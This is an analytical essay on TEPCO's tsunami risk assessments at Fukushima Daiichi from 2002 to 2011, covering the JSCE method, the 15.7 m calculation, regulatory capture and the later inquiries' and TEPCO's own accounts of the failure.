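One reading of this record is that TEPCO was too obedient. The regulator accepted a method, and the company trusted the regulator. The National Diet of Japan's English summary lends this some support, since it describes TEPCO as "obeying and relying upon" METI instead of meeting its own responsibilities. The commission also found that during the accident, TEPCO put the wishes of the prime minister's office above the views of its engineers at the plant. TEPCO's president made vague enquiries to the government that seemed meant to find out what officials wanted.

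In the matching passage of the full Japanese report, however, the commission wrote that TEPCO strongly influenced energy policy and nuclear regulation but avoided facing criticism itself and shifted responsibility to government offices. The passage does not accuse the company of obedience. Elsewhere in the full report, the commission compared TEPCO's management to a wire-puller behind the scenes. On this account, TEPCO relied on METI to take responsibility in public.

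TEPCO deferred to its regulator mainly when it already liked the official position. When NISA asked for a backcheck, TEPCO delayed it for years. NISA's oral instructions about the tsunami assumptions did not circulate inside the company. When regulators moved towards binding rules on severe accidents from 2010, the operators lobbied against the rules through FEPC.

The best evidence for deference is that NISA watched all this without objecting, which TEPCO could have taken as approval. But NISA's silence would be meaningful only if it could judge the matter itself, and the commission found that the regulators knew less than the operators and depended on them for information. In 1993, the NSC had the operators write the reasons why plants need not prepare for a long loss of power, so an operator that relied on that official position would have been relying on the operators' own opinion. (The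 English summary attributes a similar episode to NISA.)

This is why the commission called the relationship regulatory capture. It described a reversal of positions, in which TEPCO used its superior information and its closeness to METI, and worked through FEPC, to press for later or softer rules. The regulators also had reasons to avoid stricter rules. They had already declared the existing plants safe, so tightening the rules would have given opponents an argument in court against past approvals, and NISA was itself part of METI. The commission sometimes used the word "collusion", which may be more accurate, since "capture" suggests that only one side wanted the result.

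The two readings are compatible because they apply to different stages. While officials were preparing a rule, the operators worked to keep it mild. Once the rule existed, TEPCO pointed to it and left responsibility for it to the government. TEPCO therefore treated a regulatory minimum as a ceiling, and it had also helped to keep that minimum low.

The evidence for regulatory capture is strongest for the seismic guideline and the rules on severe accidents. It is weaker for the JSCE method. The commission showed that the utilities were heavily involved and that the regulator did not check the method, but not that the utilities distorted it to get a lower wave estimate. FEPC also did much of the lobbying, so the industry shares the blame, although the commission placed TEPCO at the head of Japan's ten power companies.

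Richard Meserve, who chaired the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission from 1999 to 2003, testified to the Diet commission on 27 February 2012. The commission recorded the lesson from his hearing that operators must not assume that meeting the regulator's standard is enough, and that regulators must not excuse themselves on the grounds that the operator knows more or has the primary responsibility. Meserve also described the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American operators pursue standards higher than the law requires.

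### How the other inquiries judged it

The Diet commission called the accident "manmade" and wrote that NISA's failure to demand action, combined with TEPCO's failure to act, constituted negligence. The government's Investigation Committee judged similar facts less harshly. In *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, the last chapter of its 2012 final report, it called TEPCO's and NISA's preparations for tsunamis and severe accidents insufficient. It treated the earthquake and tsunami as the major direct causes, and poor preparation as one of several factors that made the accident so large.

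*Lessons Identified by Inquiries into the Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, by Ibaraki Prefecture's nuclear safety office, presents the inquiries' findings on tsunamis side by side. The Investigation Committee's interim report reasoned that engineers can reconstruct only some past tsunamis from records, and that a wave well above the design height can disable many safety systems at once. It concluded that concrete measures against tsunamis would have been desirable. "Desirable" is much gentler than "negligence", but the reasoning is close to the Diet commission's. Both bodies treated uncertainty about tsunamis as a reason to prepare, a conclusion that does not depend on the charge of collusion.

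A private commission that also reported in 2012 treated tsunamis as a question of regulatory preparedness, and examined how far regulators' awareness had kept up with advances in knowledge about earthquakes and tsunamis. For the later ten-year investigation, the journalist Toshihiro Okuyama wrote the chapter on the company, *TEPCO and its governance* (2026). He had evidence from the criminal investigation and trials that the 2012 inquiries lacked, and he blamed management for deferring tsunami measures. He also argued that managers should not overrule their engineers' technical judgement without a valid reason when lives are at stake, and he judged TEPCO's reform to be only half finished. His emphasis on managers' decisions differs from the Diet commission's finding that the root causes lay in organisations and rules more than in any individual's competence.

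A subcommittee of the Science Council of Japan compared the Diet, government, private and TEPCO reports because their authors and other experts disagreed on some matters. *How Tsunami Heights Were Studied before the Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (Yoshida, Matsuoka and colleagues, 2017) presents the subcommittee's work on the tsunami.

### Hindsight, culture and the earthquake

TEPCO's main reply to its critics was that they were judging it with hindsight. In *Tsunami Measures and the Status of the Trial Tsunami Calculations* (June 2012), it described its alarming estimates as trial calculations based on hypothetical conditions. Staff had believed that waves of that height would not occur. Several also thought that the JSCE method gave heights averaging about twice the largest known tsunami, which they considered an ample margin.

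The objection is partly right. An inquiry that starts from a disaster naturally finds the warnings about that disaster, and rarely counts the warnings about other hazards that came to nothing. The commission's rule makes this worse, because few natural events can be ruled out entirely.

But the margin that reassured TEPCO's staff was an average measured against known tsunamis, so it gave little assurance about a source that the records might have missed. The finding about 2006 also does not rely on hindsight, because TEPCO and NISA recognised at the time that they could not show that a wave above ground level was improbable enough. A fair charge is therefore narrower than the commission's. Optimisation required TEPCO to weigh the danger, but its risk lists left out the accident altogether.

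National culture is a much weaker explanation. In his message at the front of the English summary, Kurokawa called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as reflexive obedience and reluctance to question authority. He added that other Japanese people in the same positions might well have produced the same result. But obedience does not fit well with an industry that spent years resisting its regulators. The conflict of interest between promoting and regulating nuclear power is also not peculiar to Japan. Meserve told the commission that the United States had once put both functions in one agency, and had separated them because strict regulation was impossible that way.

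Kurokawa's Japanese foreword does not contain that phrase. In it and in the Diet commission's digest of the report, he pointed to institutions: nearly 50 years of one-party rule, companies and ministries that hired graduates together and promoted them by seniority, and officials whose mission had become following precedent and protecting the organisation. These claims are specific enough to check, and other countries can have similar arrangements.

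The commission's most contested technical claim, that the earthquake may have damaged Unit 1 before the water arrived, has less bearing on the tsunami standard. In the concluding chapter of its interim report (2011), the Investigation Committee had attributed the simultaneous failure of three reactors to the tsunami. The Diet commission suspected that TEPCO blamed the wave to protect its other reactors or to argue that the event was beyond expectation, although it admitted that the company's motive was unclear. That uncertainty is a reason for caution wherever the commission inferred motives. Its findings on the study group, the unexamined method and the backcheck rest on separate evidence and would hold even if the earthquake had not damaged Unit 1.

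## TEPCO's tsunami calculations from 2002 to 2011

Between 2002 and 2009 TEPCO recalculated the tsunami height at Fukushima Daiichi several times and got results from under 5 m to 15.7 m. Most of the difference came from whether TEPCO assumed that a large earthquake could start in the part of the Japan Trench directly off Fukushima. The trench is the line on the sea floor where the Pacific plate begins to slide under Japan. The results below, in metres above O.P., come mainly from the IAEA's technical volume.

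| When | Earthquake assumed | Highest water level | What TEPCO did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The JSCE method's standard sources | 5.7 m | Raised pumps, made buildings watertight |
| 2007 | Scenarios in two prefectures' disaster plans | About 5 m | Nothing, as it had already prepared for more |
| 2008 | A large earthquake on the trench off Fukushima | 15.7 m | Asked the JSCE to study the question |
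| 2008–09 | A reconstruction of the Jogan earthquake of 869 | 9.2 m | Asked the JSCE, and looked for old tsunami sand |
| 2009 | The JSCE sources again, with newer sea-floor and tide data | 6.1 m | Raised pumps again |

### How the JSCE method works

The method replaced the largest remembered wave with a computer simulation. JSCE's *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002), the English edition, sets out the procedure:

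1. Search the records for the past tsunamis that affected the site most, and build a model of the fault behind each.
2. Simulate those tsunamis and compare the results with the recorded heights. The average ratio of recorded to calculated heights should be between 0.95 and 1.05.
3. Divide the sea floor into source regions. Give each a standard fault, at least as strong as the one needed to reproduce the largest tsunami known from that region.
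4. Vary the fault's position, depth and angles within reasonable limits, and simulate a tsunami for each variation.
5. Take the highest wave at the plant and add the average high tide. Check that the wave exceeds every past tsunami recorded or calculated there.

In its simplest form, the fault model is a rectangle on which the rock slips by the same amount everywhere. Two formulas connect its size to the earthquake's magnitude, *Mw*:

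*M₀ = μ × L × W × D* and *log₁₀ M₀ = 1.5 × Mw + 9.1*

*M₀* is the seismic moment, a measure of the earthquake's size. *L* and *W* are the fault's length and width, *D* is the slip, and *μ* is the stiffness of the rock. For a magnitude 8.2 earthquake on a shallow fault 200 km long and 50 km wide, using the JSCE's standard stiffness, the slip is about 7 m. The simulation calculates how far this slip raises or lowers the sea floor, shifts the water surface above it by the same amount, and follows the wave to the shore.

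The fourth step is the method's main safeguard, because it allows for faults in more dangerous positions than those on record. The twofold average margin that reassured TEPCO's staff came from the JSCE's own comparison with historical tsunamis. But the third step uses the largest earthquake recorded in each region, so the method assigns no large fault to a region with no recorded large earthquake. The fourth step cannot add one, because it only varies the faults from the third step.

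The Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) committee's list of earthquake types for the Pacific coast included tsunami earthquakes, in which a fault near the trench slips unusually slowly, so people feel little shaking before a large wave arrives. However, the committee's standard model had no earthquake source at the trench off Fukushima.

TEPCO ran 145 simulations with the standard sources in 2002. The highest wave came from a source nearer the coast, based on a 1938 earthquake off Fukushima whose magnitude TEPCO increased from 7.9 to 8. The calculated height, O.P. +5.4 to 5.7 m, was well above the 4 m shelf where the seawater pumps stood. TEPCO raised pumps and made buildings watertight without waiting for NISA to ask. The IAEA could not establish whether TEPCO had raised whole pumps or only their motors, or whether the work would have protected all the related equipment.

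TEPCO voluntarily did more than its permit required, but it now treated the JSCE figure as high enough, as it had previously treated 3.122 m.

### The long-term evaluation of July 2002

On 31 July 2002, five months after the JSCE published its method, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion issued its *Long-term Evaluation of Seismic Activity from off Sanriku to off Boso*. The evaluation raised the question of whether a tsunami earthquake could occur along the trench off Fukushima. The Headquarters' experts counted three tsunami earthquakes along the trench since the 17th century, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. The 1896 Meiji Sanriku earthquake killed about 22,000 people. None of the three occurred off Fukushima.

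The experts reasoned that three cases were too few to show that such earthquakes happened only in particular places. The plate boundary has the same structure along the whole zone, so a similar earthquake could occur anywhere in it. They estimated its magnitude at about 8.2 on a scale based on tsunami heights. They estimated a chance of about 20 per cent that one would occur somewhere in the zone in the next 30 years, and about 6 per cent for any particular 200 km stretch.

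The preface warned that the data on past earthquakes were insufficient, that the probabilities and magnitudes contained errors, and that anyone planning for disasters should bear this in mind. The Cabinet Office's disaster management division had asked for these sentences, according to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, a chapter of the Investigation Committee's 2012 final report.

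The Investigation Committee also interviewed seismologists, who said that before 2011 they had not expected a magnitude 9 earthquake on the Japan Trench. Many had thought that such earthquakes needed a young plate, like the one off Chile, and that earthquakes in general repeated past patterns. They had disagreed about whether tsunami earthquakes of about magnitude 8 could happen anywhere along the trench or only in specific areas.

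Kunihiko Shimazaki, who chaired Japan's Coordinating Committee for Earthquake Prediction, argued that the historical record was too short to rule out a tsunami earthquake off Fukushima. He also thought the theory about young plates did not apply, because tsunami earthquakes happened where the plates stuck together weakly. He withdrew this explanation after March 2011, when plates that had been sticking strongly produced a great tsunami, but his argument about the short record did not depend on it.

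A panel of the government's Central Disaster Management Council met 17 times between October 2003 and January 2006 to choose the earthquakes for which coastal areas should prepare. Its secretariat proposed planning for zones with a record of large earthquakes and postponing a decision on zones without one. The final report excluded tsunami earthquakes off Fukushima. TEPCO could cite this as an official position, but the panel was planning for towns, and a nuclear plant has to withstand much rarer events.

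TEPCO recognized immediately that the long-term evaluation could affect its plants. It wrote in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) that it had been "easy to imagine" that its design heights would rise if it assumed a large tsunami from the trench off Fukushima. It did not run the calculation in 2002 and left the question to the JSCE, which began studying the probability of tsunamis the following year.

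### Probability and the vote among specialists

The JSCE's subcommittee worked on tsunami probability from June 2003 to September 2005 and again from January 2007 to March 2009. It called the results an interim summary and did not publish them in full until September 2011, when they appeared as *Method of Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis*.

The 2002 method either included a possible source or left it out. The new approach could include a disputed source by using a logic tree, a diagram that forks wherever experts disagree. Each branch is weighted by how likely it is to be right, based partly on specialists' opinions, as JSCE (2014) explained in a later questionnaire to experts. According to the Investigation Committee, one branch was for tsunami earthquakes anywhere along the trench and another was for tsunami earthquakes only in specific areas.

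If experts split evenly between the "anywhere" branch, which gives one such earthquake off Fukushima every 530 years, and the other branch, which gives none, the weighted rate is one every 1,060 years. The split only halves the estimated risk, whereas the 2002 method reduced it to zero by leaving the source out of the model.

TEPCO later objected that the results of what it called a vote changed significantly with the choice of experts. This is a weakness, since the weights measure the experts' opinions. But it affects the size of the number and doesn't justify choosing zero.

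TEPCO tried out the unfinished method and presented the results at an engineering conference in July 2006. It estimated the yearly chance of a tsunami above 10 m at Fukushima Daiichi at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. According to the IAEA, TEPCO did not regard this as the actual frequency of such tsunamis. The Investigation Committee recorded that TEPCO also used the JSCE's probability work to put the chance of exceeding the design tsunami at around 1 in 10,000 a year, and judged that this was not a high risk of core damage.

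### A worked example

The long-term evaluation contains enough figures to test that judgement. If an event has a yearly probability *q*, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

Three earthquakes in 400 years make *q* about 0.0075 for the whole trench zone, or one every 133 years. One earthquake breaks about 200 km of an 800 km zone, so the rate for a particular stretch is a quarter of that, about one every 530 years, and *q* is about 0.0019. Over 30 years:

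- whole zone: 1 − 0.9925³⁰ ≈ 20 per cent
- one 200 km stretch, such as the one off Fukushima: 1 − 0.9981³⁰ ≈ 6 per cent

Both agree with the published estimates. For comparison, an expert panel of the NSC proposed in 2006 limiting the chance of core damage to about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, or 0.3 per cent over 30 years.

The yearly chance of the earthquake, 1 in 530, is about 19 times this goal. Core damage also requires that the long-term evaluation is right, that the wave floods the site, and that the flood damages a core. To meet the goal, the probabilities of these three conditions must multiply to no more than about 1 in 19.

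Suppose an engineer gives the long-term evaluation a one in two chance of being right and thinks that one in three such earthquakes would flood the site. The third probability is close to 1, because a flood above ground level could cut off all power. The product is one in six, which makes the yearly chance of core damage about 1 in 3,200, three times the goal. The first two probabilities are invented, and the rate of one earthquake in 530 years is based on only three earthquakes. But to conclude that the plant met the goal without further protection, an engineer would have had to be fairly sure that the long-term evaluation was wrong or that few such waves would reach the buildings.

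TEPCO's own estimate was less reassuring than the company thought. If most waves above the design tsunami led to core damage, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of such a wave would by itself reach the limit for core damage from all kinds of accident.

### Sumatra and the flooding study of 2006

In December 2004 a magnitude 9.1 earthquake off Sumatra sent a tsunami across the Indian Ocean and flooded the seawater pumps of the Madras nuclear plant in India. TEPCO admitted in 2013 that it should have studied the event more carefully, because several fault segments had broken together and because the earthquake cast doubt on the belief that huge tsunamis were unlikely in the western Pacific. After the 2004 tsunami, TEPCO still considered the new JSCE method conservative enough.

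NISA responded by running a study group on flooding between January and July 2006, which TEPCO attended as an observer. A trainee at TEPCO's headquarters then used Unit 5 at Fukushima Daiichi as an example to work out what successively higher waves would do to it and what measures might protect it. TEPCO did not evaluate those measures seriously in 2006, again because it trusted the JSCE height, but in 2013 it judged that some of them were still useful.

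The trainee's study assumed a given water level and traced the resulting damage, so it did not depend on seismology or on an estimate of how likely the flooding was. TEPCO therefore had a list of possible protective measures two years before it had the 15.7 m estimate.

### The 15.7 m calculation

TEPCO returned to the long-term evaluation during the backcheck, because the final report had to assess tsunamis using the latest knowledge. Between March and July 2008, TEPCO calculated the wave from a tsunami earthquake on the trench off Fukushima. The Headquarters had not specified a fault model, so TEPCO used the model of the Meiji Sanriku earthquake and moved it south. TEPCO kept the JSCE's simulation technique and changed only the tsunami source.

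The highest result was O.P. +15.7 m at the southern edge of the site, more than 5 m above the ground there. At the northern edge the water reached 13.7 m, slightly above the 13 m ground. In front of Units 1 to 4 it reached between 8.4 m and 9.3 m, below the 10 m ground around the buildings. In front of Units 5 and 6 it reached 10.2 m. In this calculation, water would enter the main site from the ends, mostly from the south, and would also be more than 4 m deep on the shelf where the pumps stood.

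In June and July 2008 TEPCO staff and managers discussed how reliable the result was and how a sea wall would affect the surrounding area. They estimated that the wall would cost several tens of billions of yen. According to a press report of August 2011, reposted on a blog as *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), company officials said that Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the division concerned with nuclear plant sites, received the result in June 2008 and approved a plan to ask the JSCE to review its guidelines. The result had reached Ichiro Takekuro, the executive vice-president in charge of nuclear plants, by June 2010. The board did not discuss the result.

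TEPCO concluded that it could not verify the technical validity of the result. Its accounts differ on when it asked the JSCE for a review. *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources*, a timeline TEPCO issued after the accident, lists the request under 2008. In its 2013 reform plan, TEPCO wrote that it had commissioned the review in June 2009. An informal request in 2008 and a formal contract a year later would explain both dates, but would also mean that TEPCO let almost a year pass before the study formally began.

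TEPCO set up a Tsunami Measures Working Group in August 2010, two years after the calculation and before the JSCE had given its answer. The employee coordinating the issue had worried that waiting for the society would delay protection even further. The group was only starting to examine what could be done.

### The Jogan tsunami

In 869 the Jogan earthquake sent a tsunami far inland across the plains of north-east Japan, leaving sand layers that geologists can date and map. A 2001 study placed the earthquake's source off Miyagi, north of Fukushima, and estimated waves of only 2 to 4 m on the Fukushima coast, which gave TEPCO little cause for alarm. In 2006 the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology and Tohoku University began surveying the sand layers, first in Miyagi and then in Fukushima.

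In 2008 the seismologist Kenji Satake gave TEPCO a draft paper that modeled a tsunami source stretching from off Miyagi to off Fukushima. TEPCO ran his models, which had magnitudes of 8.3 and 8.4, and calculated waves of 8.7 to 9.2 m in front of the six units, with no flooding of the main ground. When Satake published the paper in April 2009, he concluded that more surveys were needed to determine the source.

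TEPCO took up the suggestion and looked for tsunami sand at five places near its Fukushima plants between late 2009 and March 2010. It found some at two sites to the north and none at three to the south. TEPCO considered the results partly inconsistent with Satake's model and proposed further investigation. The inconsistency justified more study of the tsunami's source, but missing sand is weak evidence of a low wave, because a tsunami can flood land without leaving a layer that survives 1,100 years.

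The Jogan estimate of about 9 m is less well known than the 15.7 m estimate, but it is harder to dismiss because it was based on physical traces of an actual tsunami and did not rely on the disputed claim that tsunami earthquakes can happen anywhere along the trench. It was still 3 m higher than the level TEPCO had protected the pumps against.

### What NISA was told

TEPCO never formally submitted its JSCE-based results to NISA, although NISA knew about them. The IAEA noted that the estimate had almost doubled in 2002, that the main threat had shifted from an earthquake off Chile to one off Fukushima, and that neither change caught the regulator's attention for nine years.

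In June 2009, experts raised the Jogan tsunami in a working group reviewing TEPCO's interim backcheck report. In its evaluation the next month, NISA told the company to respond appropriately as research on the tsunami progressed. TEPCO briefed the agency in August and September 2009. The company's timeline describes this as a briefing on the Jogan tsunami and does not mention the 15.7 m result.

TEPCO briefed NISA again on 7 March 2011, four days before the accident. Masaru Kobayashi, who headed the agency's earthquake-safety section, later said this was the first time he had seen the company's estimates, and that he had asked for a speedy response if they were true. TEPCO planned to review tsunami preparedness at its plants by mid-April and to present a new assessment of Fukushima by October. NISA did not order immediate action.

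For almost three years, NISA, the agency that might have pressed TEPCO to act, did not have the company's highest estimate of 15.7 m. NISA had known since 2009 of the 9 m Jogan estimate, which was high enough to flood the pumps, but failed to act on it. It is therefore uncertain whether learning of the 15.7 m result earlier would have changed much.

### Caution or delay?

The IAEA recorded five reasons that TEPCO gave for not starting interim protection while the studies continued:

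- History contained no earthquake of about magnitude 8 off Fukushima.
- The JSCE method was the agreed standard, and other utilities used it too.
- The Central Disaster Management Council and the two prefectures had also left the source out.
- Japanese scientists did not consider an earthquake above magnitude 9 credible.
- The Jogan tsunami needed more research.

The third reason is the strongest. A government panel, two prefectures and many seismologists were unpersuaded, so TEPCO could reasonably consult specialists before spending tens of billions of yen. After the accident, the Headquarters' secretariat acknowledged that its evaluation method had been unable to predict the 2011 earthquake, which was far larger than any in its estimate for the trench.

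TEPCO's calculation of a 15.7 m wave assumed an earthquake of about magnitude 8, so taking the result seriously did not require believing that a magnitude 9 earthquake was possible.

The lack of a recorded tsunami earthquake off Fukushima was weak evidence that the area was safe. Three earthquakes that each break 200 km cannot cover an 800 km zone, so at least a quarter of it would have no record even if the Headquarters was right that such earthquakes could happen anywhere along it. At one earthquake every 530 years, any given stretch has a 47 per cent chance of going 400 years without one. The gap would be evidence of safety only if the sea floor off Fukushima differed from the rest of the trench, which was the point in dispute.

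The appeal to the JSCE standard has a similar problem, because TEPCO's question was whether the standard had wrongly omitted a tsunami source. The IAEA added that engineers elsewhere had long filled gaps in local records by looking at similar regions. Because earthquakes elsewhere on the Pacific rim had reached magnitude 9.5 off Chile in 1960 and 9.2 in Alaska in 1964, the IAEA thought that planners could have assumed magnitude 9 for the Japan Trench. Before 2011, many seismologists would have replied that the Japan Trench was a different kind of plate boundary.

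Referring the question to the JSCE was a reasonable way to settle the science, but it did not justify leaving the plant unchanged in the meantime. Two trial calculations using different tsunami sources had put the water metres above the pumps, and the second did not depend on the long-term evaluation. TEPCO could have protected its batteries and pumps without waiting for the JSCE, and chosen the height of a wall later.

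### Would a wall have stopped the 2011 wave?

TEPCO's 2008 decision made no difference to the accident if no affordable protection would have worked. Most of this argument concerns a sea wall, and the heights alone suggest that one would have worked. The IAEA put the 2011 tsunami at 13.1 m at Fukushima Daiichi, with flooding up to 15.5 m, and considered the 2008 result very similar. A wall along the whole seafront, high enough for a 15.7 m wave, would have been taller than the 13.1 m tsunami.

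But TEPCO might not have built that wall. Its calculation put the water below ground level in front of Units 1 to 4 and above ground level at the northern and southern ends. An engineer designing strictly for that result could have put high walls at the ends and little or nothing along the front. In 2011 the sea also rose above the 10 m ground in front of the units, so such a wall would have left the main buildings exposed.

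The earthquake was also magnitude 9, compared with 8.2 in the calculation, which by the JSCE's formula means about 16 times the seismic moment. Waves from different parts of the fault arrived at Fukushima Daiichi almost together and reinforced one another, which the JSCE method did not explicitly consider. At Daini, where they did not coincide, the tsunami height was 9.1 m. The earthquake lowered the ground at Daiichi by about 0.66 m, and any wall would have dropped with it. A wall also has to withstand the force of the water and the debris it carries, but the JSCE method dealt only with water levels.

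TEPCO might also have run out of time, because it would have had to design the wall, obtain approval and build it in the roughly 32 months between July 2008 and the tsunami.

A continuous wall with a generous margin, finished in time, might have prevented the accident or reduced the flooding enough to save some of the power supply, but a wall fitted closely to the 2008 result probably would not have. Japanese judges later disagreed about whether a wall would have prevented the accident.

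TEPCO had options besides a seawall in 2008. The company wrote in 2013 that waterproofing battery rooms or preparing backup power might have prevented the worst of the release.

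## How TEPCO explained its own failure

In June 2012, TEPCO explained the accident by describing a tsunami that no Japanese research institute had foreseen. In March 2013, it wrote that better preparation might have prevented the accident, and that its nuclear staff tended to think they had done enough once they had answered the regulator.

### The first account

TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report*, published on 20 June 2012, acknowledged inadequate preparation for tsunamis as the root cause of the accident. The company said it was poorly prepared because it could not imagine a wave higher than its estimate. This is an odd claim, because its own staff had calculated a height of 15.7 m four years earlier.

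TEPCO refused to count the 2008 result as an estimate. In a companion summary, it called the result an unrealistic height "with no probability". It objected that the earthquake source borrowed from further north had a magnitude of 8.3, slightly above the 8.2 that the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion had proposed. TEPCO also pointed out that the 2011 earthquake was neither the one in the long-term evaluation nor a repeat of the Jogan earthquake. Several stretches of the plate boundary had broken together, over an area about 500 km long and 200 km wide.

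The June report is still the clearest record of what TEPCO decided in July 2008. Sakae Muto made the decision with Masao Yoshida, who then headed the department managing the company's nuclear plants and was later in charge at Fukushima Daiichi when the tsunami struck. They judged that the JSCE method was conservative and that the plant was therefore safe. TEPCO would respond to the long-term evaluation once the JSCE had reported and clear rules were established. Until then it would keep the JSCE method as "the rule for assessment".

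TEPCO also defended its slow backcheck. After an earthquake struck its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007, NISA issued further written instructions that required new geological surveys. Few institutions had the survey equipment, and engineers were scarce because every operator had started at once. These obstacles made the report harder to finish, but TEPCO could still have protected the plant in the meantime.

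### The second account

TEPCO acknowledged that critics had called its June report self-justification from beginning to end. In September 2012 the company set up a Nuclear Reform Special Task Force to look for organisational causes. An outside body, the Nuclear Reform Monitoring Committee, supervised the task force. Dale Klein, a former head of the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission, chaired the committee.

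The task force said it was not bound by the June conclusions, because reform could not begin from the belief that the accident had been unforeseeable. It gave the committee an interim report on 14 December 2012, and TEPCO published the full reform plan on 29 March 2013. The company now contradicted its June conclusions on several points.

| Subject | June 2012 | December 2012 or March 2013 |
|---|---|---|
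| The 2006 flooding study | It assumed a water level and did not consider how likely that was | TEPCO knew that a tsunami could cut all power, and took no measures |
| The 15.7 m result | An unrealistic height | One of four missed chances to prepare |
| The JSCE method | The conservative standard, to use until the JSCE advised otherwise | A method on which TEPCO relied too heavily |
| The accident | A tsunami far beyond existing knowledge | Not merely a natural disaster, and perhaps avoidable |

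In the December report, TEPCO's task force came closest to admitting that the company had treated regulatory minimums as ceilings. It wrote that people at the company had thought "we only had to meet the requirements set by the regulatory authority." But that sentence concerns severe accident measures, such as ways to vent a damaged reactor or share power between units, not tsunamis.

In December, the task force admitted that TEPCO had been "deeply dependent on the JSCE" on tsunamis and had not been inclined to investigate further and judge for itself. The task force also said that the company had given too little weight to experts who said a massive tsunami off Fukushima could not be ruled out, and that it had seen a risk that the regulator might force it to take "excess measures".

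In March 2013, TEPCO applied its general admission about standards to tsunamis, listing among the problems a belief that satisfying laws, standards and guidelines was sufficient. It added that the whole nuclear organisation, including top management, had so often had to respond to official instructions that people tended to think responding was enough. The guideline for tsunamis was the JSCE method, which was partly the industry's own work.

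### Why the JSCE's answer counted for so much

TEPCO's managers thought that an in-house calculation was too weak a basis for spending money. They also expected the public to accept a figure more readily if it came from a learned society's method. According to the reform plan, some JSCE members had raised the possibility of a tsunami beyond expectations, but they were in the minority and the society did not adopt their view. TEPCO's safety and design departments did not realise that the method gave no assurance about the trench off Fukushima, and in effect they took this gap as evidence that the area was safe.

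The company had also divided the problem between departments in a way that hid its seriousness. The tsunami specialists knew that research on past tsunamis along that coast went back only about 400 years. They trusted the method's margin to cover rarer waves and did not warn anyone else how uncertain this was. Nuclear designers, by contrast, generally ignore an event only if they expect it less than once in a million years.

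The specialists were civil engineers with no training in severe accidents, so they had little idea what an error of a few metres would do to a reactor. The plant designers were better placed to work that out, but they waited for the specialists to give them a tsunami height before studying any protection. Once the specialists had calculated a height with the accepted method, nobody had the job of asking what would happen if it was wrong.

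### How admitting a gap became expensive

TEPCO's task force drew the underlying causes as a "negative spiral", a diagram of boxes and arrows in which each failing feeds the next. Together with the company's analyses of severe accidents and tsunamis, it gives roughly this sequence:

1. TEPCO assumes that its plants are safe. It finished its severe accident measures in 2002, and periodic reviews found its reactors no worse than foreign ones.
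2. With safety apparently settled, managers concentrate on the capacity factor, the share of a plant's possible output that it actually produces.
3. A proposal for a new safety measure now implies that the plant is not safe after all.
4. TEPCO expects neighbours and regulators to respond by demanding perfect protection, and a shutdown until it is ready. It also fears that opponents will use the admission in lawsuits to cancel reactor permits.
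5. Staff therefore investigate new dangers half-heartedly, and the company does not announce them. Outsiders have no reason to question the assumption that the plants are safe.

The minimum becomes a ceiling at step 3. Before that, a standard is only the least that TEPCO must do, and nothing discourages it from doing more. Once the company uses the standard as proof that the plant is safe, any extra protection casts doubt on that proof.

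A simple calculation shows how strong the effect can be. An operator that weighs only safety and cost will adopt a measure when its benefit *B* exceeds its price *C*. If adopting it also brings a probability *p* of a shutdown that costs *S*, the condition becomes

*B > C + p × S*

Suppose that watertight doors for one reactor cost ¥1 billion, and that admitting the need for them carries a one in ten chance of a year's shutdown. Each reactor that TEPCO restarts now adds about ¥100 billion to its yearly earnings, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Tepco's Rebuilding Still Far from Complete* (2026), so the expected loss from a shutdown is ¥10 billion. That raises the effective cost of the doors to ¥11 billion, while a ¥50 billion sea wall would rise only to ¥60 billion. The price of the doors and the one in ten chance are invented, but the pattern holds for other numbers. The fear of admitting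 a gap adds the same amount to the cost of every measure, so it raises the cost of cheap measures by the largest proportion.

TEPCO's spending fits this explanation. It raised its seawater pumps by 20 cm in 2002, and raised them again in 2009, after calculations with the JSCE method gave higher water levels. Doing this work did not mean admitting that the plant fell short of the accepted standard, because the work kept the plant in line with it. Both jobs were also cheap, so the spending could reflect ordinary thrift rather than a fear of admitting a gap.

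TEPCO wrote in 2013 that a crack in a core shroud, the steel cylinder around a reactor core, could mean a long shutdown and cost tens of billions of yen, although dealing with it did not improve safety. The company was willing to bear such costs, which were of the same order as its estimate for the sea wall, because it could recover them by keeping the reactors running. Yet it did not make the battery rooms watertight, which would have cost far less but would not have raised the capacity factor.

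The same reasoning explains why an operator might do only what the rules require and also oppose stricter ones. If meeting the rules proves that a plant is safe, a stricter rule suggests that it was unsafe before. FEPC opposed making severe accident measures compulsory partly because of a lawsuit over the permit for another company's plant, Ikata.

### Two foreign warnings

TEPCO had responded similarly to accidents abroad that had nothing to do with the JSCE. In December 1999, a flood breached the defences of the Blayais nuclear plant in France and cut off power. TEPCO studied why the walls had failed and confirmed that Japanese designs assumed the most severe tsunamis and tides conceivable, but it paid no attention to how easily a flood had knocked out the power supply. In the reform plan, it attributed this partly to cost and extra work, and partly to the fear that admitting an event beyond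 the design basis was possible could lead to a long shutdown or the loss of a permit.

In March 2001 the Maanshan plant in Taiwan lost its outside power, and its emergency diesel generators failed to start. The NSC and NISA told TEPCO to investigate. The company answered that its good maintenance made a similar accident very unlikely, and that staff could deal with one early if it happened. The authorities accepted this answer and the investigation ended. TEPCO had not examined what losing all power would do to a reactor, but it could now say that the regulator was satisfied.

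### The 2008 decision

Shortly before it received the 15.7 m result, TEPCO had seen the consequences of not telling the public about a hazard. In 2003 it had concluded that seven faults under the sea near Kashiwazaki-Kariwa might be active. It told NISA but, seeing no safety problem, did not tell local residents. One of those faults caused the 2007 earthquake. In December 2007, TEPCO strengthened the role of its Engineering and Public Relations Coordinator, whose job was to represent residents' point of view.

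In June 2008 the general manager had the coordinator attend the internal discussions of the 15.7 m calculation, but TEPCO did not announce the result. In 2013 the company explained that its nuclear departments had no practice of publicising dangers that had not yet led to an incident. This was because managers feared that news of an uncertain risk would worry local residents and reduce the plants' running time.

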